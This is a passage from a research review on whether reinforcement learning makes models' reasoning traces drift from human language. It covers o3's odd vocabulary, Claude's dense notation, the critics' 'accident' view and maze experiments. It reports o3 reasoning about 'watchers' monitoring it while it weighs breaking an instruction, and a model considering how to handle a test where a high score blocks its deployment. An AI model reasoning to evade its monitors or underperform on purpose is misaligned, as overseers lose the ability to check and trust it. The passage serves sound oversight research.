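### New behaviors, new combinations and new wording

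Researchers often describe all of these changes as "new reasoning", but the phrase can refer to three different claims.

A new behavior is a kind of step or strategy that the base model does not use at all. DeepSeek's hope for non-human pathways is partly a hope for new behaviors, but the evidence for them is weak. In one of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning taught a model only to work backward from a result. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 39 to 96 percent on problems suited to that method. On problems better solved by working forward, its accuracy stayed at about 12 percent, and it never discovered how to work forward. A model that had learned both methods quickly learned which to use, and its overall accuracy rose from 47 to 96 percent.

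A new combination joins familiar steps in a way the base model would almost never produce. The string functions, longer arithmetic puzzles and compressed circuit solutions are good evidence that training produces such combinations, at least on artificial tasks. Whether a compressed procedure counts as a combination or a new behavior depends partly on definitions, because a model that reuses the procedure no longer has to write out its parts.

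A model's wording can change without any change in its ability. For example, a model could carry out a routine calculation in shorthand that no person would recognize. In the token-substitution study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made wording more uniform, reducing the average number of different openings among 16 responses to an AIME problem from 15.6 to 3.2. On one problem from AIME 2025, the base model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model checked for it and got the right answer. A person could describe that check in ordinary English.

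## The view that reasoning text drifts from human language unless something holds it there

Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to move the wording of reasoning traces steadily away from human language. They argue that unless developers prevent it, the words in a trace will come to mean something other than what a human reader takes them to mean. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has defended this view in the most detail.

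Schoen is mainly concerned with semantic drift, a gradual change during training in what a model uses a word to mean. Schoen claims that outcome-based reinforcement learning causes significant semantic drift when developers do nothing specific to stop it, but thinks that measures that take little effort could probably prevent much of the problem. Schoen does not claim that models will invent a language from scratch.

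### Why meanings might move

Suppose a model starts to write "watchers" where a person would write "graders", and its later steps treat the two words as meaning the same thing. It reaches the same answer and gets the same reward. A person who used words this way would confuse other people and have to stop, but during training only the model writing a trace has to use it. Schoen loosely compares this to private notes and the languages of isolated communities, which also change when outsiders don't need to understand them.

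GRPO can change what words mean in a model's reasoning, because it reinforces an odd usage that happens to appear in several right answers, even if the usage did nothing to produce them. The next round of training starts from the changed model. A KL penalty can slow this drift, but if developers keep updating the reference model, as DeepSeek did, each update makes the latest usage the baseline the penalty measures against.

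This argument shows that meanings can move, not that they will move far. A base model has learned from human text how words relate to one another, and its reasoning depends on those relations. If it began to write "even" for odd numbers, its next steps would go wrong, and it would earn less reward until training had rebuilt all the relations involving that word. Words with precise, frequent uses therefore have some protection against drift even without a KL penalty. Vague words have less, as do words for things that people seldom need to name, such as the unseen program that will score a model's answer.

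Schoen also expects traces to become compressed, because developers commonly penalize length, but considers semantic drift the harder problem for readers. Readers can see when a sentence is missing words, but they may not notice when a familiar word is used in a new sense.

### Drift before reasoning models

The idea predates reasoning models. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two chatbots to bargain over items such as hats and balls, and rewarded each for the value of what it got. When both chatbots learned at once, their messages diverged from ordinary English. One widely reported exchange consisted largely of the words "to me" repeated. The researchers avoided the problem by training only one chatbot, against a fixed partner that had learned from human negotiations.

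Around 2020, other researchers studied "language drift" in translation games. One model translated French into English, a second model translated that English into German, and training rewarded only the quality of the German. The two models could get better at the whole task while the English got worse. A reasoning trace is similar to that English because it is an intermediate text that training does not score.

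In September 2024, days after OpenAI released o1, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, said you can tell reinforcement learning has been done properly when models stop using English in their chains of thought. He was treating drift as a sign of success, since a model that no longer depends on English may have found something more efficient.

The early experiments show that a reward can pull language away from human usage. But they used models that were small and had learned from little human text compared with a modern base model, so there were fewer relations between words to disrupt. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how fast a large model would drift.

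### The vocabulary of o3

Most of the evidence about large models comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in its traces with those in general web text and looked for extreme outliers. Words such as "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions" were far more common in the traces.

Web text is a rough baseline, because any specialized writing overuses some words, as a cookbook overuses "simmer". The subject of the tests could explain some outliers, since many of o3's traces came from tests of whether the model would deceive people. But Schoen reports that the unusual words were even more common when o3 answered science questions from GPQA, which have no obvious need for a word like "overshadow".

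Counting a word doesn't reveal its meaning, so Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked at how o3 used particular words in copies saved at different points during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. OpenAI published their findings in March 2026 as *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story a model has been given.

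The researchers gave each copy five test scenarios. In one, the model records measurements above a permitted limit and can falsify them. In another, it gets an impossible programming task. The researchers tracked four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and whether each use referred to something inside the scenario or outside it. The words were rare early in this training. Later copies used them more often, and more of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be overseeing or scoring the model.

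In one test, the model was instructed not to use code for its intermediate calculations. Its trace shows it considering doing so anyway, then writing, "They can inspect vantage of conversation—they will know because I'm executing code". "They" are people or programs that might be monitoring it. "Vantage" normally means a place to look from, but here it seems to mean the thing being looked at, or the monitors' view of it. The sentence roughly means that the monitors can see the conversation and will notice the code. The odd word slows a reader down but doesn't hide the point. Other oddities are harder to interpret. In another scenario, the model inserts "(makes illusions)" into a sentence about its final reward, and nothing nearby explains the phrase.

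"Watchers" and "scoreboard" are easier to understand than "(makes illusions)" but were harder to find. OpenAI reports that spotting them took extensive manual review, whereas words like "overshadows" stand out. A program that searched traces for "grader" or "evaluation" would also miss "watchers" and "scoreboard".

These uses may also have risen because o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight in general as training went on. As an invented example, suppose an early copy used "scoreboard" 10 times, twice for a grader, and a later copy used it 40 times, 32 of them for a grader. The share of uses that refer to a grader would rise from 20 to 80 percent, but both copies would use the word in its ordinary sense eight times. Extending a word to a subject the model now discusses more often could still mislead a reader who didn't know about the change, but it is milder than the word losing its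 ordinary meaning. Comparing how early and late copies interpret the same sentence about a scoreboard would help separate a change of subject from a change of meaning.

The timing supports Schoen's view. The new uses spread before safety training began, so safety training can't have caused them. OpenAI had not yet trained o3 on alignment scenarios like these, which suggests that the usage developed on other tasks and carried over.

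The finished o3 sometimes repeats words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in long, apparently meaningless runs. Schoen now attributes this repetition almost entirely to later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on traces. The finding surprised Schoen. In this case, training directly on traces seems to have made them less readable in at least one respect, although one might expect it to keep them close to human language.

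All of this concerns a single model, which critics consider an outlier, and it leaves open whether the odd words help o3 reason.

### "Redwood" as a general term

OpenAI's models have also come to use a proper name more broadly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong evaluator, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI suggests that the name seems to stand for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation, so this may not be a simple mistake. In the five test scenarios, traces mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Most uses were connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. A few concerned topics such as mine safety, apparently when the model was recalling or inventing tests similar to the one it was taking.

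People extend names in the same way when they call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. But reinforcement learning may not have caused the model to do this. Redwood Research has published widely discussed work on AI deception and oversight, so a base model could already associate its name with the whole subject. OpenAI reports how often the name appears in each scenario, but these rates don't show when the usage began. Counting the name in the output of the base model and of copies saved throughout training would show how much of the usage came from pretraining.

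### Gibberish that earns rewards

Meta reports that gibberish from Code World Model, its model for programming, became less common early in reinforcement learning but could return when attempts containing it succeeded.

The arithmetic of group-based training can account for both changes. Let p be the share of all attempts at a question that succeed, and g the share of gibberish attempts that succeed. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a gibberish attempt is

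(g − p) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 40 percent of all attempts succeed but only 10 percent of the gibberish ones do, gibberish gets about −0.61 on average, and training makes it rarer. If the model later becomes able to reach the right answer despite the gibberish, g rises and the penalty shrinks. Once g exceeds p, training favors gibberish.

Gibberish can also become more common by chance while it is still worse on average, because a rare success on a hard question strongly reinforces any nonsense in the reasoning. One such success has little effect among thousands of questions, but several with similar nonsense early in a run could lead the model to produce it regularly.

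Meta's finding supports the premise that outcome-based training doesn't penalize unreadable text in itself. It gives less support to the claim that traces drift by default, because the gibberish declined at first. The reward kept the text closer to human language as long as nonsense led to wrong answers. The finding also concerns text with no apparent meaning rather than semantic drift, in which words change their meaning.

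### Dense notation in Claude's traces

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the system card, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic calls the reasoning text "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret than that of prior models". The difficult passages are usually telegraphic or full of jargon, and in rare cases they are almost completely illegible.

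Anthropic used other Claude models to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the model's training. Researchers then read many of the summaries and related transcripts. They found illegible reasoning, with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis, during very long attempts in a few reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and settings in which the model practices).

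A card puzzle produced the most extreme cases, and the highest rate of them. Near the end of training, the model began the puzzle in understandable language, but in most attempts with long reasoning its text gradually became incomprehensible. In the excerpt Anthropic prints, hyphens and arrows join nearly all the words into unbroken strings. Rows of skull emojis mark dead ends, and the model writes the German curse "verdammt" and a long scream in capital letters.

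Some of the excerpt can still be decoded. The puzzle resembles FreeCell, a solitaire game in which the player can park a few cards in spare cells while rearranging the columns. "K♣→t2" apparently means moving the king of clubs to the second column, and "t1-dig" means uncovering the cards buried in the first. At one point the model lists the six of spades, jack of diamonds, nine of hearts and two of clubs, then writes "FOUR" and four skulls. Elsewhere it writes "FULL" when three cards are parked. These notes seem to mean that its plan needs four spare cells when only three exist. The model then calls the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER", probably because that card would occupy a cell for too long.

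The card puzzle is a different case from o3's "watchers". Many of the symbols are abbreviations for cards, columns and moves, and a keen solitaire player's notes might look nearly as strange. The language also deteriorates within a single attempt, whereas semantic drift in Schoen's sense happens between stages of training. To find out whether that drift also occurred here, researchers would have to compare how versions of the model from early and late in training write about the same puzzle after the same number of moves.

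Anthropic notes that the model typically returns to more normal language shortly before it uses a software tool or replies to a person, which fits Schoen's argument well. A program has to be able to process a tool call, and a reader has to be able to understand a reply. The model can still write ordinary English, but it uses the strange notation when only its own later steps depend on the text.

The change also appeared in tests after training. In an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions per model, one AI model probed the model being tested and another scored the transcripts. One score was for "illegible thinking", defined as text that is un-human-like and difficult to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher than all three earlier Claude models in the comparison. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't directly measure how well people understand the text, since an AI judge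 may follow passages that people can't. Early users also complained of dense, hard-to-follow writing in places, so the tendency may have extended beyond the traces.

### Later models and what would count against the view

Legibility did not steadily worsen with each new Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a review of summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. The review did not find the drift into dense notation that Anthropic had seen in Mythos 5. The closest cases were single stray tokens in foreign scripts within otherwise coherent reasoning. But the audit flagged more illegible thinking in Opus 5 than in its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

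In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more illegible thinking than in Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5. The new model also outperformed Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, so a developer can make a model more capable without making its traces less legible, at least over one generation.

The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. As an experiment, Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare the Mythos 5 assessment with the company's internal discussions. According to its review, staff had expected some of Mythos 5's regressions as likely consequences of decisions made to improve it in other ways. It is unclear from the review whether the loss of legibility was one of these regressions. If it was, different decisions could explain why the next models wrote more clearly.

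Someone who expects drift by default can attribute the clearer traces to training that prevented it. Schoen explains the readable traces of earlier Claude models this way, suggesting that Anthropic had in effect trained on the traces, partly by starting new models from the reasoning of older ones. This may be correct, but it makes the view hard to test. If unreadable traces are evidence of drift and readable traces are evidence of undisclosed countermeasures, no commercial model can count against the view. Critics have raised this objection, and it is strong as long as developers keep most details of their training private.

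R1-Zero comes closer to a fair test, because it had no example traces to imitate. Schoen cites its poor readability and language mixing as evidence of what happens without countermeasures. However, DeepSeek did not measure whether any words changed meaning, and some of these problems may have come from the base model.

A better experiment would train two copies of each of several base models with outcome-based rewards, one with a strong KL penalty toward the original model and one without. People would then read passages from different stages of training, without knowing which stage or copy each came from, and say what selected words referred to. Other researchers could check those readings against what the model did next. If readers' accuracy did not fall for the copies trained without the penalty, even after long training, the view that reasoning text drifts by default would be wrong for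 those models. If accuracy fell only for those copies, the case for drift would depend less on o3.

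## The view that unreadable reasoning is an accident of particular training runs

Critics of Schoen's view think o3 is an exception. They attribute its strange traces to how OpenAI trained it and related models, and expect that other developers can train just as hard without the same result. Two pseudonymous writers, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, have argued this at length, often in exchanges with Schoen on the forum LessWrong. Neither claims that reinforcement learning always leaves a model writing tidy English. According to nostalgebraist, models of current ability could reason roughly equally well in several styles, so the style a model ends up with depends on the details of its training, including the style it started with.

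### How other models write

nostalgebraist has read traces from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and finds all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Several of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably received more reinforcement learning. If more training reliably made traces stranger, theirs should be at least as strange.

R1's trace for one chemistry question discusses in complete sentences whether a single carbon atom can carry both a fluorine atom and an alcohol group. o3's trace for the same question alternates short remarks about the shape of the molecule with lines such as "But vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade".

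This comparison relies on one experienced reader's impressions, and developers rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning a model received. Many open models were trained on R1's output, so ten readable models may amount to far fewer than ten independent results.

### Shorthand borrowed from people

1a3orn looked for the beginnings of a new language in traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, using puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model began each trace in nearly complete sentences, but later dropped verbs, left out spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. DeepSeek had penalized long traces during training, so this could have been the start of a more compact private language.

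If so, the abbreviations should save tokens, but mostly they don't. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Cat" and "Bird" take one token each, as do "Ct" and "Bd". One later passage took 92 tokens as the model wrote it and 89 after 1a3orn spelled out the words.

People abbreviate to save keystrokes, but a model doesn't type, so the abbreviations look more like an imitation of human notes than a way to avoid the length penalty. The occasional Chinese words in these traces also suggest imitation. A few contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, such as 到 for 道, both pronounced *dào*. This is an easy mistake for someone who types Chinese by sound, and the model probably learned it from human text.

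This is good evidence about the origin of one model's shorthand. It counts mainly against the idea that models invent a more efficient language, a claim Schoen doesn't make. Drift could produce wording no more efficient than English. 1a3orn acknowledged that the analysis had not addressed this possibility, but still considers it unlikely.

### Why training might stay near its starting point

The KL penalty gives the accident view some theoretical support. In its simplest form, training with the penalty maximizes

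average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model stays fixed, the ideal solution gives each trace a probability proportional to

probability under the reference model × e^(reward ÷ β)

Two traces with the same reward keep their original relative probability. If the starting model writes correct solutions in plain English 20 times as often as in private shorthand, the ideal trained model does too.

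Small differences in reward can defeat this protection when β is small. At β = 0.001, if one trace's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, perhaps because it is shorter, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GRPO rescales rewards, so the exact figures differ in practice, but a weak penalty can't preserve a style that lowers reward.

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. They taught the model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings,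 then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks to see what they had forgotten.

At similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost a good deal, most of all in mathematics. The amount a model forgot closely followed the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task. A curve based on that divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

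In a simpler experiment, the same kind of curve explained 96 percent of the variation. A small network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behavior. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so closeness to the starting point mattered more than the training method. The summary in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives only the 96 percent figure, which makes the result for language models look stronger than it was.

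Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task to find out why reinforcement learning changed models less. Two methods used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also penalized wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers changed it less, whether or not they penalized wrong answers.

The researchers also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of training converges on the always-correct model closest to the starting one. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a question, 95 in ordinary English and 5 in an odd style, and that 40 percent of the English attempts and 60 percent of the odd ones are correct. Keeping only the correct attempts leaves 38 in English and 3 in the odd style. The odd style's share rises from 5 to about 7 percent, then stops growing because every remaining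 attempt is correct.

Real training has no such clear stopping point. It adjusts one network on thousands of questions, so a style that succeeds on one question can become more common on the next. Shenfeld and colleagues did not examine the wording of traces, and they note that the behavior of the largest models is still unknown. Their results are evidence against large, unnecessary changes of style, but many small ones could still accumulate over a long training run.

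### Inheriting an earlier model's style

The same experiments suggest that imitation can change a model much more than reinforcement learning can, because the examples may be unlike anything the model would have written. This supports 1a3orn's claim that mid-training largely determines the style of a trace. If developers include an older model's traces in mid-training, the new model can pick up the older model's oddities.

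1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same unusual words as o3's. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen said that the phrase "let's craft" seems to have lasted through several generations of models. The models might instead share these words because they have the same base model, or because OpenAI repeated the training conditions that first produced them.

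If 1a3orn is right, o3 and its successors are a single piece of evidence for drift, and counting each model separately would exaggerate that evidence. Counting readable models separately would likewise exaggerate the evidence against drift if those models learned from one another.

### Where o3's repetitions came from

The most extreme examples of unreadable reasoning from o3 are long runs of repeated words. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), 1a3orn collected possible explanations for strange traces, including some in which the odd text has no useful function.

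nostalgebraist tested o3 by asking it to work out the meaning of a string of its own favorite words. The model tried synonyms, initials and letter codes. It then fell into repeating a phrase containing the same words, 14 times in a row, and ended the run with "(lol)". It never remarked that it was producing the kind of text it was trying to explain. Schoen replied that a model may be able to use words in its reasoning that it can't explain when they appear in a question. That is possible, but it is hard to see what the later copies of the phrase could add.

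The best evidence that the repetitions were an accident is Schoen's finding that they come mostly from safety training. Schoen obtained traces from o3 after the reinforcement learning that raised its ability but before the safety training. These traces contained the odd vocabulary but far fewer repetitions. The safety training used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns partly by imitating traces that reason about written safety rules.

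Schoen's comments on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* include a sample of a model's reasoning from before safety training. The model is taking a test in which a high score would prevent its deployment, and it considers how the test could distinguish a cunning model from an incompetent one. One step begins, "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". The step is easy to follow without its first four words.

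This finding means the most striking traces no longer count as evidence that reinforcement learning makes reasoning unreadable. It doesn't show that imitation always harms legibility, and it can't explain why OpenAI found that the use of words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" changed before safety training. nostalgebraist agrees that even the earlier traces are harder to read than those of any other model they have used, including R1-Zero.

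### When the server is at fault

Some unreadable text comes from badly configured servers rather than from training. Many companies run copies of open models such as R1 on their own servers. If a server is set up badly, it can miscalculate the probability of the next token, which makes a working model produce nearly random words. nostalgebraist calls this "token soup" and has seen it in final answers as well as traces.

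This problem affected *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a prominent study by Jozdien. Its main finding, as quoted in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, was that every model trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, except Claude, often produced illegible traces. R1 was among the worst, and one of its traces includes the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

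In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with Jozdien's code but on a different company's servers. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scored the traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to traces that were harder to follow.

| Server company | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
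|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original study) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, but at least a fifth of Targon's scored 7 or more. On the questions with the least legible original traces, 78 percent of Targon's answers and 48 percent of Novita's were wrong. Both companies apparently compressed the model's parameters in the same way, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

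Drift is stored in a model's parameters, so it should appear on any server that runs the model properly. Changing the server removed the gibberish and improved accuracy, which is strong evidence of a fault at Targon. Jozdien found the repeat "pretty convincing" and accepted that the study lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But the repeat covered only R1, and Jozdien thinks the results for QwQ, an Alibaba model, may depend less on the server. Jozdien also thinks Schoen's broader argument still holds up without the study.

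### What could change either side's mind

Schoen's main reply to the accident view is that readable traces, such as Claude's, may reflect hidden pressure from developers. A developer can reward readable reasoning directly, fine-tune a model on clean examples, or accidentally let the system that assigns rewards see the traces. Anthropic did the last of these in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Schoen finds very clean traces more worrying than messy ones, because a model that produces them may have learned to make its reasoning look acceptable.

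nostalgebraist is one of the critics who object that this reply could absorb any observation, and points to the dispute over R1. Schoen first cited R1's unreadable traces as evidence of drift. When nostalgebraist objected that R1 usually writes clearly, Schoen pointed out that DeepSeek had trained it on readable examples. nostalgebraist also doubts that occasional accidental exposure explains Claude's readability, given that deliberate training on o3's traces apparently made them worse.

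Schoen makes a similar complaint about the accident view, whose defenders can blame each new oddity on another flaw in training. For example, Apollo Research found that 0.55 percent of the reasoning tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. nostalgebraist considered this typical of OpenAI's models, but the accident view had not predicted that particular change. Both complaints seem fair, because as long as training details stay private, defenders of the accident view can appeal to undisclosed mistakes and their opponents to undisclosed countermeasures.

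The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Schoen accepts that the long repetitions do almost nothing useful, and guesses that o3 first repeated some words for no clear reason and only later learned to use them. nostalgebraist accepts Meta's report of successful gibberish as some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish. 1a3orn at first suspected that researchers had published only the strangest one in a thousand of o3's traces, but withdrew this after seeing how common the odd words were. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces as in web text.

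nostalgebraist also made a prediction that could fail, saying it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3. The dense traces that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5 later put this under strain. The worst passages are arguably as hard to read as o3's, but no published test compares the two models' typical traces on the same tasks. The clearer traces of Claude Opus 5 fit the idea that the problem was specific to one model's training. They would also count against simple inheritance if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on unfiltered traces from Mythos 5, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

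An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on clear traces and another on traces full of o3's vocabulary, then train both with the same long run of reinforcement learning, with no reward for readable reasoning. If the clear copy stayed clear while the other kept its odd words, Schoen's view would be hard to defend, at least for that model. If the clear copy also became steadily harder to understand, and the same happened with base models from several developers, unreadable reasoning would no longer look like an accident.

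## The view that human-sounding traces are weak evidence of human-like thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, doubts that even a readable trace reveals much about how a model reached its answer. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that a trace can help a model even if it doesn't mean what it seems to mean to a reader.

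Kambhampati and colleagues argue that because outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, the steps in the trace need not be valid or lead logically to it. They suggest that the human tone may be an imitation of "cultural routines" in the training text. When a person says "aha", the word can mark a sudden change in their thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, because its input at the next step differs only by the added word. They are right about the input, but the model's internal prediction of the answer could still have changed just before it wrote the word, and researchers can test for this.

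If the words in a trace don't help through their meaning, they must help in some other way. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace may make a correct answer more likely by adding to the prompt, whether or not a person can read it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written text as carrying the state of the computation from one cycle to the next, since a model computes each token in a separate cycle. That state need not match the English meaning of the words.

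Kambhampati and colleagues allow that traces can contain reasoning a person can follow, but they think this may be an accident of the training data, so users shouldn't rely on it. Their criticism doesn't cover research into how a trace helps the model itself. A study therefore counts against their view only if it shows that a sentence affects the answer in the way its meaning would suggest, not just that it has an effect.

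### Mazes with another maze's trace

Nobody can mechanically check whether pages of R1's English are valid reasoning, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which a program can check every step. A model had to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a 30-by-30 grid where some cells were walls.

The example traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

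f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell 3 steps from the start, with the goal 2 columns and 4 rows away, has a value of 3 + 6 = 9. The trace records each cell with its coordinates and both costs, once when the algorithm adds it to the list and again when it finishes with it.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. Each model learned from 500,000 mazes, each paired with a trace and a correct path. A checking program then replayed every new trace and rejected any that explored a wall, finished with a cell that was not on the list, or led to a different path from the one in the answer.

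One model, trained and tested on mazes without loops, found a correct path 79.9 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of those answers followed a valid trace. A second model, trained and tested on mazes with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2 percent, and 81.1 percent of its correct answers followed a valid trace. A third model was tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data, and only about half of its correct answers followed a valid trace. Some of the rejected traces may have been mostly right, however, because one malformed entry invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens.

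Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the problems, so each maze kept its own correct path but came with the search record of an unrelated maze. Models trained on this data never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others or better. They solved 83.3 percent of the mazes without loops and 89.1 percent of those with random walls, well above the 56.2 percent for models trained on correct traces. A model trained only on paths solved 10.0 percent of the mazes without loops.

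Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not reliably make the traces more valid either. On the mazes with random walls, it raised the first kind of model's accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. On the mazes without loops, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on swapped traces to 99.5 percent, but still none of that model's traces were valid.

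The experiment also suggests that trace length may match difficulty only on familiar problems. On the kind of maze used in training, the rank correlation between the length of the trace and the length of the A\* search was 0.98. For the same model on mazes with random walls, it was 0.02. Given 100 grids with open space between start and goal, the model solved only five and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

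### From small models to large ones

The maze results show that traces can improve a model's answers even when their content has nothing to do with the problem, but not that R1's traces work this way. The small models had never seen language, so their symbols had only the meaning the maze data gave them. A pretrained model has already learned which sentences follow from which, and it may rely on that knowledge to produce the next step in its trace.

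It is also unclear why swapped traces helped. Writing a trace may give a model more computation before it answers, or training on search records may teach it how grids work. Training a model on swapped traces and then making it answer without writing one would help distinguish between these explanations.

Valmeekam and colleagues partly addressed the question of scale by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained base model, on 50,000 mazes, with the search records written as English sentences. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by this model and by the small model, which had ten times as many examples. Both trained on mazes without loops.

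| Test mazes | Small model: paths only | Small model: correct traces | Small model: swapped traces | Qwen3-8B: paths only | Qwen3-8B: correct traces | Qwen3-8B: swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves carved by a random walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
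| Randomly placed walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

The researchers consider the two sets of results largely consistent because Qwen improved greatly over its untrained version even with swapped traces. But it improved just as much when trained on paths alone, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing. Correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points on mazes with long corridors, where every correct answer followed a valid trace. The content of the trace apparently did matter for this pretrained model, though correct traces lowered accuracy on the caves.

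Other experiments with pretrained models gave mixed results. In the Countdown experiments described earlier, traces filled with placeholder tokens did not help Llama, while traces that showed backtracking did, even when they ended in a wrong answer. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct final answers did better at question answering than models fine-tuned on correct traces. A pretrained model can evidently benefit from traces with many mistakes, but these results don't show that any text would work as well.

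### How often checking changes an answer

Self-checking makes traces sound more human than any other feature does, and its purpose is obvious enough that researchers can test whether it works. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including an updated version of R1. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems, from MATH500 to AIME. A language model marked every point where a trace reached a possible final answer, and people judged 94 percent of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

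Over 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A check that confirms an answer can still be genuine, since people who add up a bill twice usually get the same total. If most first answers are right, most genuine checks will confirm them. A better measure is the share of wrong answers that get corrected. Suppose a model's first answers are right 75 percent of the time and its final answers 78 percent. Reflection has then corrected, on balance, 3 of every 25 wrong answers, or 12 percent. That is a modest benefit from reflection that takes up to half of the text. The study also left out checking done before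 the first complete answer, when mistakes may be easier to fix.

Kang and colleagues found that training models on traces with more reflection mainly taught them to solve problems correctly the first time, even though the traces looked like examples of self-correction. They made versions of Qwen3-8B's traces that stopped after the first, second or a later answer, up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two other models of similar size on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models that saw the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those that saw the least. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from correcting mistakes.

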